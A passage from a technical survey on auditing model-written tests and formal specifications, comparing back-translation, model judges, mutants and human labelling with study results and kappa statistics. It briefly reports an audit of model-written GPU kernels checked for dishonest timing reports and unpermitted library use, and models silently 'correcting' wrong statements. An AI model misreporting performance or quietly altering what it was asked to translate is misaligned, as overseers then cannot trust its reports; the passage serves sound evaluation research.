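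If every damaged text in such a benchmark has been edited and every faithful text is original, a judge can score well by spotting edits. To prevent this, the researchers rewrote 1,029 of the formal texts without changing their meaning. For example, the contract for the requirement "Swap two integers" has two postconditions. A harmless rewrite joins them with "and", while a damaged version applies only if the first integer is zero. The researchers used a prover to confirm that each Dafny and Lean rewrite was equivalent to the original. For Isabelle and Rocq, they used only rewrites that preserve the meaning of any statement, such as adding a double negation.

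Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the descriptions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged them. The researchers told the describer to leave out structure that carries no meaning, and gave the judge a list of harmless rewrites and of the kinds of mismatch to look for. To make the comparison fair, they gave the same list to a direct judge, also Sonnet 4.6. Each score below is the mean of the percentage of faithful texts accepted and the percentage of unfaithful texts rejected, so guessing would score 50.

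| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Direct judge with the list | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| Back-translation, judge also sees the formal text | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| Back-translation | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

Back-translation beat the direct judge with the list by 4.2 to 6.0 points. On the Isabelle statements, it corrected 128 of that judge's mistakes and made 46 new ones. In Lean, it corrected 148 and made 91 new ones.

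Most of the gain came from accepting faithful texts that the direct judge had wrongly rejected. In Lean, the share of faithful statements accepted rose from about 70% to 87%, but the share of unfaithful statements rejected fell from 95.9% to 88.4%, so nearly three times as many unfaithful statements got through. An auditor who mainly wants to find unfaithful tests might well prefer the direct judge if faced with a similar tradeoff. In Dafny, whose contracts are closest to tests, back-translation improved both figures.

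The researchers then changed one part of the method at a time:

- Letting the describer see the requirement lowered the score by 0.8 to 3.0 points. The share of unfaithful texts rejected fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points, as one would expect if the describer was repeating the requirement.
- Showing the judge the formal text as well as the description cost 1.4 to 4.5 points, mainly because the judge then rejected more faithful texts.
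- Removing the description from that second version, so that the judge had only the requirement and the formal text, cost a further 2.8 to 6.0 points.
- Leaving some of the harmless rewrites out of the list changed the score by less than a point, so the list wasn't simply giving the judge the answers.

The benefit of back-translation depends heavily on the judge. The next table shows, for four judges, how many points it gained over judging directly with the list. These experiments used the weaker version, in which the judge also sees the formal text.

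| Judge | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning off | +27.0 | +15.1 | +23.6 | +1.0 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | +9.2 | +10.7 | +13.1 | +3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.6 | +1.9 | +0.5 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.3 |

Back-translation gave no gain for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge in the study. As a direct judge with the list, Gemini scored 92.2 to 95.6, higher than Sonnet 4.6 with back-translation in all four languages. Choosing a better judge therefore improved scores more than adding a describer. The researchers did not test Gemini as a judge that sees only the description, the arrangement that worked better for Sonnet, so a small gain may remain.

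The benchmark is also easier in some ways than a real audit. Negated statements make up 92% of the unfaithful texts in Isabelle and 83% in Rocq, and a negation is the easiest error to notice. A translator's mistakes are more likely to resemble the weakened Dafny contracts.

### Contrary evidence from *Mathesis*

Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Mathesis*, found that back-translation did worse than a direct judge. They tested both methods on Lean statements that models had written for problems from China's college entrance examination and that people had labelled as correct or incorrect. They used DeepSeek-V3 for every role. In the table, precision is the share of accepted statements that were correct, recall is the share of correct statements that were accepted, and F1 combines the two. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

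| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Incorrect statements accepted per 100 correct ones in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 73% | 100% | 0.85 | 37 |
| Back-translation | 93% | 50% | 0.65 | 4 |
| Clause-by-clause direct judge | 94% | 89% | 0.92 | 6 |

Back-translation scored lower on F1 because it rejected half of the correct statements. It also accepted far fewer incorrect ones, but F1 does not count correct rejections. A judge that accepted everything would also have a recall of 100%. Back-translation is the more useful of the first two methods if the auditor has time to read every rejected test by hand. Without that check, an estimate based on it would greatly overstate the translator's error rate.

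The third method gets most of the benefit without a description. One call to the model splits the problem into conditions and conclusions. Another compares each with the Lean code and rates the match as perfect, slightly inconsistent or seriously inconsistent. One serious inconsistency is enough to reject the statement. *FormalRx* (2026) reran this method with the same model and prompts and got comparable results. However, the method passed a few of the statements that had all the right conditions but the trivial conclusion "True". A unit test with careful set-up and a meaningless assertion could pass in the same way.

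Back-translation led to more wrong rejections of faithful texts for Yu and colleagues in *Mathesis*, and fewer for Amster and colleagues. Amster and colleagues gave their models a list of harmless differences to ignore, which probably explains part of the gap, since the list alone raised a direct judge's score by 3 to 5 points. Their models were also newer. They created most of their errors by applying fixed rules, while the errors in *Mathesis* came from models trying to translate. A test translator's errors are of the second kind, so *Mathesis* may be the more relevant study, though its result is less favourable to back-translation.

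### Comparing clause by clause

Liu and colleagues combined back-translation with comparison by clause in a tool called Monty, which turns English statements about Java methods into assertions. It works as follows:

1. A model writes five candidate assertions for the statement.
2. The tool runs each candidate with the method on automatically generated inputs and records whether it holds.
3. A model describes each candidate in English.
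4. A judge lists the clauses in the statement and in the description. It checks that every clause of the statement is in the description and that the description adds nothing important, then gives a score from −1 (contradiction) to 1 (perfect match). The tool averages eight scores and drops candidates below 0.6.
5. From the remaining candidates, the tool picks the best one that held on the generated inputs and the best one that failed.
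6. If both exist, it looks for an input on which they differ and asks the user which result is right.

The fifth step matters for an audit because the tool doesn't assume the statement is true of the program. A tool that kept only assertions that hold would mistranslate false claims into true ones.

The researchers tested Monty on 541 statements about 22 Java classes. The table compares the model's first attempt with the assertion Monty finally chose. Monty sometimes returns nothing, so the last two columns give its success rate over all statements and over those for which it returned an assertion.

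| Statements | Model | First attempt correct | Monty correct, all statements | Monty correct, when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True (416) | GPT-oss | 85.3% | 89.7% | 92.8% |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder | 75.0% | 75.7% | 91.6% |
| Written by a person (39) | GPT-oss | 74.4% | 84.6% | 86.8% |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder | 64.1% | 59.0% | 85.2% |
| Code deliberately changed (20) | GPT-oss | 60.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
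| | Qwen2.5-Coder | 60.0% | 60.0% | 75.0% |
| Statement deliberately wrong (66) | GPT-oss | 54.5% | 57.6% | 61.3% |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder | 16.7% | 7.6% | 22.7% |

On true statements, Monty's answers were more reliable than the first attempts. For Qwen2.5-Coder, this was almost entirely because Monty gave no answer when the candidates looked poor, since the share of all statements translated correctly barely changed.

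The results for deliberately wrong statements are much worse. First attempts fell from 85.3% correct to 54.5% for GPT-oss, and from 75.0% to 16.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models are biased toward assertions that look valid, so they tend to correct a wrong statement instead of translating it. The checks did little to fix this. For 47 of the 66 wrong statements, none of Qwen2.5-Coder's five candidates was correct, so Monty had no correct one to choose. It still answered 22 times and was right 5 times.

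Both models are fairly weak by current standards. On a sample of 96 true statements, GPT-5.5's first attempts were correct 88.5% of the time and Monty's answers 95.6%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 90.6% and 92.6%. The researchers did not test GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 on the wrong statements.

Monty's reliability can't be credited to back-translation alone, since the tool also runs its candidates. The researchers therefore tested several ways of scoring the match in isolation, using all the candidates from GPT-oss. The figures are areas under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

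| Scoring method | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Direct judge | 0.622 |
| Back-translation, one overall comparison | 0.610 |
| Back-translation, clause by clause | 0.618 |
| Back-translation, clause by clause, with the method's documentation and examples | 0.659 |

None of these methods separates good assertions from bad ones well. Plain back-translation was no better than a direct judge, and splitting the texts into clauses made little difference until the judge also had documentation and examples. The best method scored only 0.510 on the statements with changed code, though there were just 20 of them.

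### Settling a disagreement with an input

The last step in Monty deals with cases that a comparison of two texts cannot settle. For example, one statement about Java's `ArrayList` is that after an insertion at a valid index, the value at that index will be the inserted element. A candidate assertion checked this by calling `equals` on the value stored in the list, which crashes if the inserted element is `null`. The description of the assertion, that the element at the index "equals the inserted element", is a reasonable account of the code but leaves out the defect. The judge gave it a perfect score of 1.0.

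A second candidate handled `null` correctly. The tool found that inserting `null` made the two candidates give different results, and it asked whether the statement should hold in that case. The answer identified the correct candidate. A person can answer such a question without reading either assertion.

The same idea works for ambiguous claims about `dedupe`. If the claim is only that it "removes repeated elements", one test might expect [3, 1, 2] for the input [3, 1, 3, 2] and another [1, 2]. Asking the person who wrote the explanation which result they meant is quicker and more reliable than asking a judge which test is closer to the wording. If a model wrote the explanation and nobody can say which result was meant, the auditor should classify the claim as ambiguous.

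The evidence for this step is limited. The step applied to only 15 statements with GPT-oss and 16 with Qwen2.5-Coder, counting cases in which at least one of the two candidates was correct. Nine of these statements were true for each model, and the tool chose correctly for all nine with GPT-oss and for seven with Qwen2.5-Coder. In addition, a program that knew the correct assertion played the user, whereas real users would sometimes answer wrongly.

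### How errors get through

The `null` example shows how a vague description can hide a defect. Stricter instructions help only partly, since the prompt in that study already told the describer to include every condition, bound and `null` case. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (2024) has a model describe a piece of code and rebuild the code from the description, then checks whether the rebuilt code means the same as the original. An auditor can check a test's description in a similar way, by having a model write a new test from the description and running both tests on the same mutants. If the describer summarised T1 as "checks that duplicates are removed", the rebuilt test would probably reject a program that returns its input unchanged. T1 accepts that program, so the auditor would know that the description was wrong.

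A model may also describe a unit test badly by inferring a general rule from one example. If a test expects [1, 2, 3] for [1, 2, 2, 3], the model may write that the function keeps elements in order of first appearance, but that input cannot establish this. The describer should report the input and expected output and leave any general rule to the judge.

Two errors can also cancel out. Suppose the claim is that `count(n)` returns the whole numbers from 1 to n, including n, and the translator writes:

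```python
assert count(5) == list(range(1, 5))
```

In Python, `range(1, 5)` stops at 4, so this test rejects a correct program. A describer that makes the same mistake will write that the result should be the numbers from 1 to 5, and the judge will report a perfect match. Using a different model as the describer makes this less likely but does not rule it out, since many models share misconceptions. Meek and colleagues used a judge from a different model family for this reason. Running the test on a program that satisfies the claim would expose the error.

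A judge can also make the opposite mistake and object to wording. An early version of Monty asked whether each text logically followed from the other, and Liu and colleagues found the models too sensitive to differences in phrasing. In the numerical-analysis audit, the textbook calls a matrix stable if some constant bounds all its powers. The Lean definition took the constant as an input, which is a standard way to write such definitions. The direct judge read this as an extra condition and rejected the definition, though the researchers considered it faithful. Requiring the judge to name a program that satisfies one text and violates the other should reduce such objections. For T1, the judge can easily name a program that returns [1, 2, 3]. If it can't find such a program, its objection may concern only the wording.

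### From contracts and theorems to unit tests

None of these studies audited unit tests. Amster and colleagues and Sun and colleagues studied contracts, Liu and colleagues studied assertions about a method's result or state, and the rest of the evidence concerns theorem statements. All of these can be as general as the prose they came from, so it was reasonable to ask whether they were equivalent to it. With example tests, the judge has to reason about one direction of implication at a time, which is where the numerical-analysis judge made its mistakes.

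To decide whether the claim about `dedupe` implies [3, 1, 2], the judge must also apply the claim to [3, 1, 3, 2]. That is simple here but could be hard for a claim about tax rules or date formats. One precaution is to have the judge write down the result the claim predicts for the input without seeing the test's expected value. A program can then compare the two. This keeps the expected value from influencing the judge, much as hiding the claim keeps it from influencing the describer.

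Real unit tests may also be longer than the texts in these studies. Amster and colleagues point out that their contracts and theorems were all short enough to take in at once. Real tests build objects, load files and replace parts of the system with stand-ins, and a description that covers only the assertion leaves out this setup. The describer should therefore report the scenario and the check separately.

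Models are trained on far more Python and Java than Dafny or Rocq, so a direct judge is probably more accurate on unit tests than on contracts. The gain from back-translation shrank as the judge improved, so it may be smaller for unit tests than the 4 to 6 points measured on formal texts.

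## Checking against human labels

All the methods so far depend on someone reading the claim correctly. An auditor who misreads it writes the wrong violating program, and a judge that misreads it approves the wrong tests. Amster and colleagues could use a prover to confirm many of the labels for the harmless rewrites in *claimcheck*, but no prover can confirm that a test matches an English sentence, so people have to judge that. People misjudge tests too, and more often than they realise, so an audit has to measure how reliable its labels are.

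### A labelling protocol

An annotator needs the claim, any nearby text that limits it, the function's signature and the whole test, including the code of any helper functions. The auditor should hide anything that could suggest the answer:

- The pass or fail result, because a failing test looks wrong even though a faithful test of a false claim must fail.
- The body of the function. An annotator who knows that `dedupe` returns [3, 1, 2] may accept F2, which expects that list, although the false claim about last appearance predicts [1, 3, 2].
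- The translator's name, because annotators may trust some models more than others.
- The judge's verdict and the results on mutants and permitted variants. The labels serve to check these results, so annotators should not know them.
- The other annotator's label.

For each test, the annotator answers two questions. Does the test reject any program that satisfies the claim? Does it accept any program that violates the claim in the test's own scenario? The answers determine the label:

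| Label | Rejects a program that satisfies the claim | Accepts a program that violates it | Example for [3, 1, 3, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | No | No | T2, which expects [3, 1, 2] |
| Too weak | No | Yes | T1, which compares sets |
| Too strong | Yes | No | T3, which also requires `xs` to stay unchanged |
| Different property | Yes | Yes | A test that expects [1, 3, 2] |
| Ambiguous claim | Depends on the reading | Depends on the reading | Any test of "removes repeated elements" |

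An annotator who chooses "ambiguous claim" should write down both readings and the result each predicts. Annotators should record a poor choice of input, such as [1, 2, 3], separately.

Two annotators label every test independently. A third person then resolves their disagreements and records the reason for each decision. The auditor should keep the original labels, because agreement has to be measured on those and not on the adjudicated ones. Zhong and colleagues reported both sets of labels for their hand check of SpecGuardBench.

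Li, Song and colleagues (2026) followed a similar procedure in *KernelAudit*, which audits the validators that accept or reject model-written GPU kernels (small programs for graphics processors). Two annotators reviewed 120 kernels without seeing the automatic verdicts or knowing where each kernel came from. They disagreed about at least one property for 29 of the kernels, and a third person settled those cases in writing.

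Some disagreements in the review arose because the annotators and the audit used different definitions. One kernel left its main matrix multiplications to an existing library. It failed the audit, whose policy required the kernel to do this work itself. Both annotators passed it because it declared its use of the library, which their instructions allowed. Li and colleagues report seven disagreements of this kind, in which the annotators and the audit agreed about what the kernel did but not about whether it was allowed. The same could happen with T3 if annotators believed that any good `dedupe` must leave its input unchanged. Their instructions should therefore define a faithful test exactly as the audit does and include worked examples.

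### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of tests that both annotators label the same way. If nearly every test is faithful, this share can be high even when neither annotator reads the tests, because both may label almost everything faithful.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

```
kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)
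```

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less. Suppose two annotators, A and B, label 100 tests:

| | B: faithful | B: unfaithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: faithful** | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| **A: unfaithful** | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| **Total** | 94 | 6 | 100 |

They agree on 92 tests. Each of them calls 94% of the tests faithful, so if they had assigned their labels at random in those proportions, they would both have said "faithful" 88.36% of the time and both "unfaithful" 0.36% of the time. The calculation is:

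```
observed = (90 + 2) / 100                   = 0.92
expected = 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06        = 0.8872
kappa    = (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872)   = 0.29
```

The low kappa points to a real problem. Ten of the tests received an "unfaithful" label from at least one annotator, but the annotators agreed on only two of those ten. The translator's measured error rate could be anywhere from 2% to 10%, depending on how the adjudicator rules.

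The same raw agreement would be much more convincing in a balanced sample. If the annotators had agreed on 46 faithful and 46 unfaithful tests and disagreed on the other eight, with each annotator calling four of those faithful, the expected agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.84.

KernelAudit is a more extreme example. The annotators labelled each of the 120 kernels on whether its output was correct, whether it used a library for its main work without permission, and whether its reported running time was honest.

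| Property | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Correct output | 90.8% | 0.740 |
| Use of libraries | 80.0% | 0.582 |
| Honest timing | 96.7% | −0.006 |

Timing has the highest raw agreement, at 96.7%, but the lowest kappa, which is below zero. The annotators disagreed about the timing of only four kernels, and almost all their labels were "honest". With so few disagreements, kappa could be negative only if the two annotators never agreed on a violation. The 96.7% agreement is therefore no evidence of whether they would recognise dishonest timing.

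If the translator is good, a random sample of its tests will contain few unfaithful ones. The auditor can add tests that the judge or the mutants flagged, without telling the annotators which they are, and then weight the results to correct for the oversampling. The auditor should also publish the full table of counts, because readers can't tell from kappa alone whether the disagreements concern rare labels or common ones.

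Kappa measures consistency, not accuracy. Two annotators who misread a claim in the same way will agree perfectly.

### How well programmers judge assertions

To measure accuracy, researchers need assertions they already know to be correct or incorrect. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, used postconditions that language models had written for the earlier study led by Endres, who also worked on the new experiment. They chose 26 short Python functions, each with one correct and one incorrect postcondition. A postcondition was incorrect if it failed on at least one output that the function's description allowed. In this audit's terms, such a postcondition was too strong for its description and would raise a false alarm.

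The 86 participants were Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. Each was asked to judge ten postconditions, some correct and some not. They saw the function, its description and the postcondition, usually with a comment explaining the postcondition. They had to assume the function was right, decide whether the postcondition described it correctly, and rate their confidence from 0 to 5.

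| Postcondition | Judged accurately | Mean time when right | Mean time when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 73.9% | 103 seconds | 108 seconds |
| Incorrect | 49.0% | 123 seconds | 97 seconds |

The programmers accepted 74% of the correct postconditions and 51% of the incorrect ones, so their judgements had some value, but they missed about half of the errors. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether or not the postcondition was correct and whether or not they judged it correctly, so it didn't help identify mistakes. Programmers who caught an error spent longer on it than those who missed it, which suggests that many of the wrong acceptances were quick.

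The largest gap was for a function that returns the sorted, distinct elements that two lists share. The incorrect postcondition rebuilt the expected result from the first list but did not remove repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right answer is [1], but the postcondition required [1, 1]. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this postcondition recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it. The pattern was reversed for another function, where 82% recognised the incorrect postcondition but only 18% accepted the correct one.

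In these cases, a second label may not catch the first annotator's mistake. If each annotator accepted an incorrect postcondition 51% of the time and their errors were independent, both would accept it 26% of the time. But for the function with the two lists, both would be wrong about 81% of the time. Their agreement would look high, and because their labels matched when both were wrong, the test would not go to an adjudicator.

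Kaufman and colleagues had designed the experiment to study comments. Some comments matched the postcondition exactly, some added a condition, some left one out, and some did both. A fifth group of tasks had no comment. The researchers preregistered the prediction that comments would help, but they found no overall improvement, even from exact comments. Comments that left out a condition lowered the odds of a right answer by about 40% compared with exact comments. Accuracy was 54% with these comments and 63% with no comment, though the researchers treat that difference as anecdotal. The same comments raised confidence from 3.99 to 4.25.

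The auditor should therefore strip comments from a test before giving it to annotators, as with the describer in back-translation. Annotators also should not see the describer's summary, because it may leave out a condition, and comments with that flaw misled the programmers.

More experienced annotators may not solve the problem. Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience, skill in Python or practice in writing assertions predicted accuracy. But the participants were volunteers who received a $12 gift card for up to an hour's work and had no training for the task. Trained annotators with clear instructions might do better. A unit test with one concrete input may also be easier to judge than a postcondition that must hold for every input.

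The experiment provides less evidence about tests that are too weak. The programmers also rated how completely each postcondition described the function. For correct postconditions, these ratings had a small but statistically significant correlation (0.18) with the share of faulty programs that the postcondition rejected. An annotator's impression of how thorough a check is therefore cannot replace running it on mutants.

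### Asking for a counterexample

An annotator who calls a test unfaithful should have to give a counterexample, like the judge in back-translation. If the test is too strong, the counterexample is an output that the claim allows but the test rejects, and if the test is too weak, it is an output that the claim forbids but the test accepts. T3 also checks `xs`, so for T3 the annotator would need to describe a program, such as V1, rather than just an output. The auditor can then run the test on the counterexample, so a human only has to judge whether the claim allows that output.

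Annotators should also look for a counterexample before they call a test faithful. They can cover the test's expected value, work out from the claim what the result should be, and then try to think of an output that the test would wrongly pass or fail. They should record the outputs they tried in the log.

A follow-up study by Kaufman and colleagues gives this advice some support. Ten other programmers thought aloud while judging five postconditions each. They judged a postcondition incorrect 29 times, and in 18 of those cases they worked through an example on which it failed. Of the 12 judgements that relied on intuition, 7 were wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38. The numbers are small, and the researchers had picked mostly functions that gave unusual results in the main experiment. The programmers also tended to use failing examples to confirm an existing suspicion. Nobody has yet tested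 whether requiring a counterexample makes annotators more accurate, but it does make their labels much easier to check.

A counterexample can settle a dispute between reviewers. In *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), three reviewers scored translations of textbook mathematics into Lean from 0 to 10. One statement was that a group of matrices, meaning a nonempty set closed under products and inverses, contains the identity matrix. The reviewers gave its translation 10, 5 and 2. Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set that contains only the zero matrix meets every condition in the translation but doesn't contain the identity. Anyone who knows this example can see that the translation is wrong.

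Later checks in Lean found at least three unfaithful translations that had passed a majority vote. One of them left out the condition that *a* is no greater than *b*, without which the statement is false. The reviewers also differed in strictness. Among 67 translations that the automatic judges had rejected, one reviewer considered 22 faithful. Another scored 62 of them and considered only 8 faithful.

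Adjudicators should see both annotators' counterexamples and be free to leave a case open. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2026), two experts labeled 599 outputs of models that turn prose requirements into logical formulas. The experts disagreed on three (kappa 0.99). After discussion, they decided two of the three were faithful, which overturned a stricter reading that the automatic judges had shared. They could not agree on the third, so the researchers recorded it as unresolved and left it out of the comparison with the judges.

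### Checking expected outputs with a panel of programs

Annotators often have to work out what a program should return. A single reference implementation can mislead an auditor who takes the answer from it. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*. They gave two models competitive programming problem statements, with up to three examples, and asked for tests consisting of an input and an expected output.

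To check the tests, the researchers assembled a panel for each problem from programs that other people had written and that the benchmark listed as accepted. If every program in the panel finished and gave the same output for an input, they used that output as the answer. On 114 problems held out for the final evaluation, with three programs in each panel, the expected outputs from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B matched the panel 27.8% of the time and those from Qwen3.5-9B 50.1% of the time. A model could write up to three tests per request, and the panel confirmed every test in only 2.5% of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's responses and 5.1% of Qwen3.5-9B's. Both models are small, and a current frontier model would probably do much better.

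A common remedy is to replace the model's expected output with the output of one accepted program. This fixes wrong answers but not invalid inputs. Suppose a test calls `dedupe` on the tuple (3, 1, 3, 2), although the claim is only about lists. A tuple is a Python sequence that a program cannot change. The original `dedupe` returns [3, 1, 2], so the test looks sound. V1, the variant that empties its input, crashes because it cannot empty a tuple. If V1 were in a set of supposedly faulty programs, the test would be counted as catching a fault, even though V1 satisfies the claim.

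Liang and colleagues found that this kind of undeserved credit can account for most of an apparent improvement. They compared a simple method, in which the model wrote up to three tests, with an "evolution" method that also made six mutated inputs. They selected at most three tests from each method and measured the share of real faulty programs those tests caught, using programs that had played no part in the selection. They scored the selected tests against one accepted program, then removed every test on which another program in the panel failed or disagreed. The table shows evolution's apparent gain in percentage points.

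| Problems | Model | One reference | Two references | Whole panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Qwen2.5 | 10.6 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| Development | Qwen3.5 | 13.4 | 3.7 | −1.5 |
| Final evaluation | Qwen2.5 | 11.6 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Final evaluation | Qwen3.5 | 12.6 | 4.0 | 2.2 |

The single reference had inflated the gain by 9.5 to 14.9 points, and adding one more program removed most of the inflation. The panel also showed that, with the same number of candidate tests, asking the model three separate times without mutating anything caught 6 to 19 points more of the faulty programs than evolution did.

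The programs in a panel can be wrong too, or they can disagree about a valid input. To find out how often, the researchers took 300 of the 1,110 inputs on which a panel had failed or disagreed and had two doctoral students in software engineering label them independently. The students saw the problem statement, the examples and the input, but not how the input had been made, how any program had behaved or what the panel had decided. They chose one of five labels for each input: valid, outside the problem's limits, malformed, ambiguous, or not enough information. For a valid input, they also had to work out the right output.

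Both students called 275 of the inputs invalid and 18 valid, and they disagreed on the other seven. The sample overrepresented some groups of inputs, so the researchers reweighted the results. They estimate that both students would call 94.4% of all the disputed inputs invalid and 3.6% valid. The students agreed on validity 97.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.825. The 97.7% is close to the raw agreement on timing in KernelAudit, but it is much more informative because the students here agreed on 18 cases of the rarer label.

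A panel's disagreement is therefore strong but not conclusive evidence that something is wrong with an input. It may be weaker evidence when auditing a translator, because most of the disputed inputs came from mutation, which easily produces inputs outside the problem's limits. Among 50 disputed inputs that a model had written in separate attempts, the students jointly considered an estimated 28% valid. A translator also writes its inputs directly, so an auditor who discarded every disputed test could lose a fair number of good ones. It is better to send these tests to the annotators.

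For the 18 inputs that both students considered valid, their own answers supported the single reference in 13 cases and another program from the panel in one. In the remaining four, their answers did not clearly support either. The researchers set aside 67 cases for adjudication, including every disagreement, but the published estimates do not include the outcome. Neither student used the label "ambiguous". This may be right, because competition problems are unusually precise, but annotators may also be reluctant to say that a text has no clear meaning. Explanations of code are often vaguer, so auditors should be suspicious if the label never appears.

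For an audit of claims, the panel can be several programs written independently to satisfy the claim. Running every test on all of them before the annotators start would show which inputs and expected results need the most attention.

### Judge errors as translators improve

Human labels are too expensive to collect for every test, so auditors use them to validate a judge and then rely on the judge. Zhang and colleagues did this for translations of 227 university-level mathematical statements into Lean. A translation passed if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it at least 9 out of 10. On a random sample of 59 translations from a separate system, this rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 91.5% of the time.

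Although that figure suggests an auditor could safely reuse the judge, GPT-5.2's rejections meant something quite different when the researchers used it as the only judge of translations by two newer models.

| Translator | Rejected by GPT-5.2 | Real translation errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with search and Lean feedback | 64 | 53 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 | 3 | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25 | 1 | 4% |

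Of the 50 rejections of the newer models' work that were not caused by translation errors, 32 were mistakes by the judge, GPT-5.2. Another 11 were caused by defective textbook statements, such as ones that were false as written, and 7 had both causes. GPT-5.2 often rejected correct translations because they expressed the mathematics in an unusual way. It once scored identical translations from two models differently, giving one 10 and the other 2.

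The judge did not need to get worse for this to happen. Let *e* be the share of translations that are unfaithful, *f* the share of faithful ones that the judge wrongly rejects, and *m* the share of unfaithful ones that it wrongly accepts. The share of its rejections that are real errors is:

```
e(1 − m) / ( e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f )
```

Suppose *f* and *m* are both 10% and the judge reads 1,000 translations:

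| Unfaithful translations | Unfaithful and rejected | Faithful but rejected | Share of rejections that are real errors | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 270 | 70 | 79% | 34% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% | 18% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% | 11% |

As the translator improves, it makes fewer errors, but the judge still rejects the same proportion of faithful translations. In the last row, the apparent error rate is eleven times the true one. The same would happen with tests.

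The evidence for the newer models is weaker than for the older one because people did not label the newer models' rejected translations. Instead, Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed each one with access to Lean, GPT-6.1 Sol checked the review, and the two models' findings determined the label. On 69 rejections that people had already labelled, this procedure found 47 of the 57 unfaithful translations and cleared 8 of the 12 faithful ones. Claude Opus 5.5 was also reviewing its own work. But some mistakes by the judge, GPT-5.2, can be identified without relying on anyone's opinion. In ten cases, it accepted one model's translation and rejected the other's essentially identical one, and Lean proved the two equivalent in nine of them.

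Simple changes to the judge helped only a little. When the researchers counted a rejection only if Claude Sonnet 5 also rejected the translation, the share of rejections that were real errors rose from 7% to 12%. Asking GPT-5.2 five more times left 37 of the 50 mistaken or disputed rejections in place. Giving it the definitions that each translation used made almost no difference.

A stronger model is not necessarily a better judge. Aruta and colleagues compared six judges with expert labels. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, agreed best with the experts, with a kappa of 0.59. GPT-5.4 scored 0.24 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.16, although GPT-5.4 was the best translator among the models without special training. Both GPT models rejected many formulas that differed only slightly in naming, such as "patient_discharged" for "discharged". The auditor should choose a judge by how well it agrees with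 human labels for the same kind of claim and test, not by its general ability.

An old judge can still rank translators correctly if it wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects tests at the same rates for all of them. But its estimate of how often a new translator fails cannot be trusted until annotators have labelled some of that translator's tests. The sample should include both tests the judge accepted and tests it rejected. The review of the two newer models covered only rejections, so the number of errors GPT-5.2 missed in their work is unknown.

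An auditor needs to have many accepted tests labelled, because a good translator makes few errors. In *Beyond Compilation*, an expert checked 70 of the older system's translations that both judges had accepted, and confirmed that 67 were faithful. From that sample, the true share of unfaithful translations among accepted translations could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 12%. Even if annotators found no errors in 300 accepted tests, the auditor could conclude only that the error rate was probably below 1%.

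## Combining the measurements and judging the explanation

Each way of checking a test misses some kinds of error, so an auditor combines several to measure the translator's error rates. The auditor then uses those rates to decide how much to trust a pass or a fail.

### Which method finds which error

In the table below, a scenario is unreachable if it never exercises the behaviour in the claim. The set-up may fail, as with the missing CSV file, or the input may be unable to expose a violation, as when a test of `dedupe` uses [1, 2, 3].

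| Method | Weak check | Excess demand | Different property | Ambiguous claim | Unreachable scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log of one run | Placeholders only | No | No | No | Crashes only |
| Programs that violate the claim | Yes | No | Sometimes | No | Yes, by comparing outputs |
| Programs that satisfy the claim | No | Yes, with a suitable variant | Yes | If independent programs disagree | Crashes only |
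| Back-translation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Human labels | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |

"Yes" means that the method can expose the error, though it will still miss some cases, and this applies to human labels too.

A sensible order of work runs from cheap to costly:

1. Run every test and log missing tests, crashes and placeholders.
2. Run the tests on a program that does nothing and on standard mutants, to find checks that almost never fail.
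3. Back-translate each test and have a judge compare the description with the claim.
4. For a sample of claims, write violating programs and permitted variants. For false claims, also write a program that makes the claim true.
5. Have people label a random sample of all the tests, plus the tests on which the methods disagree.

The random sample is essential because the disagreements alone can't reveal errors that every method missed.

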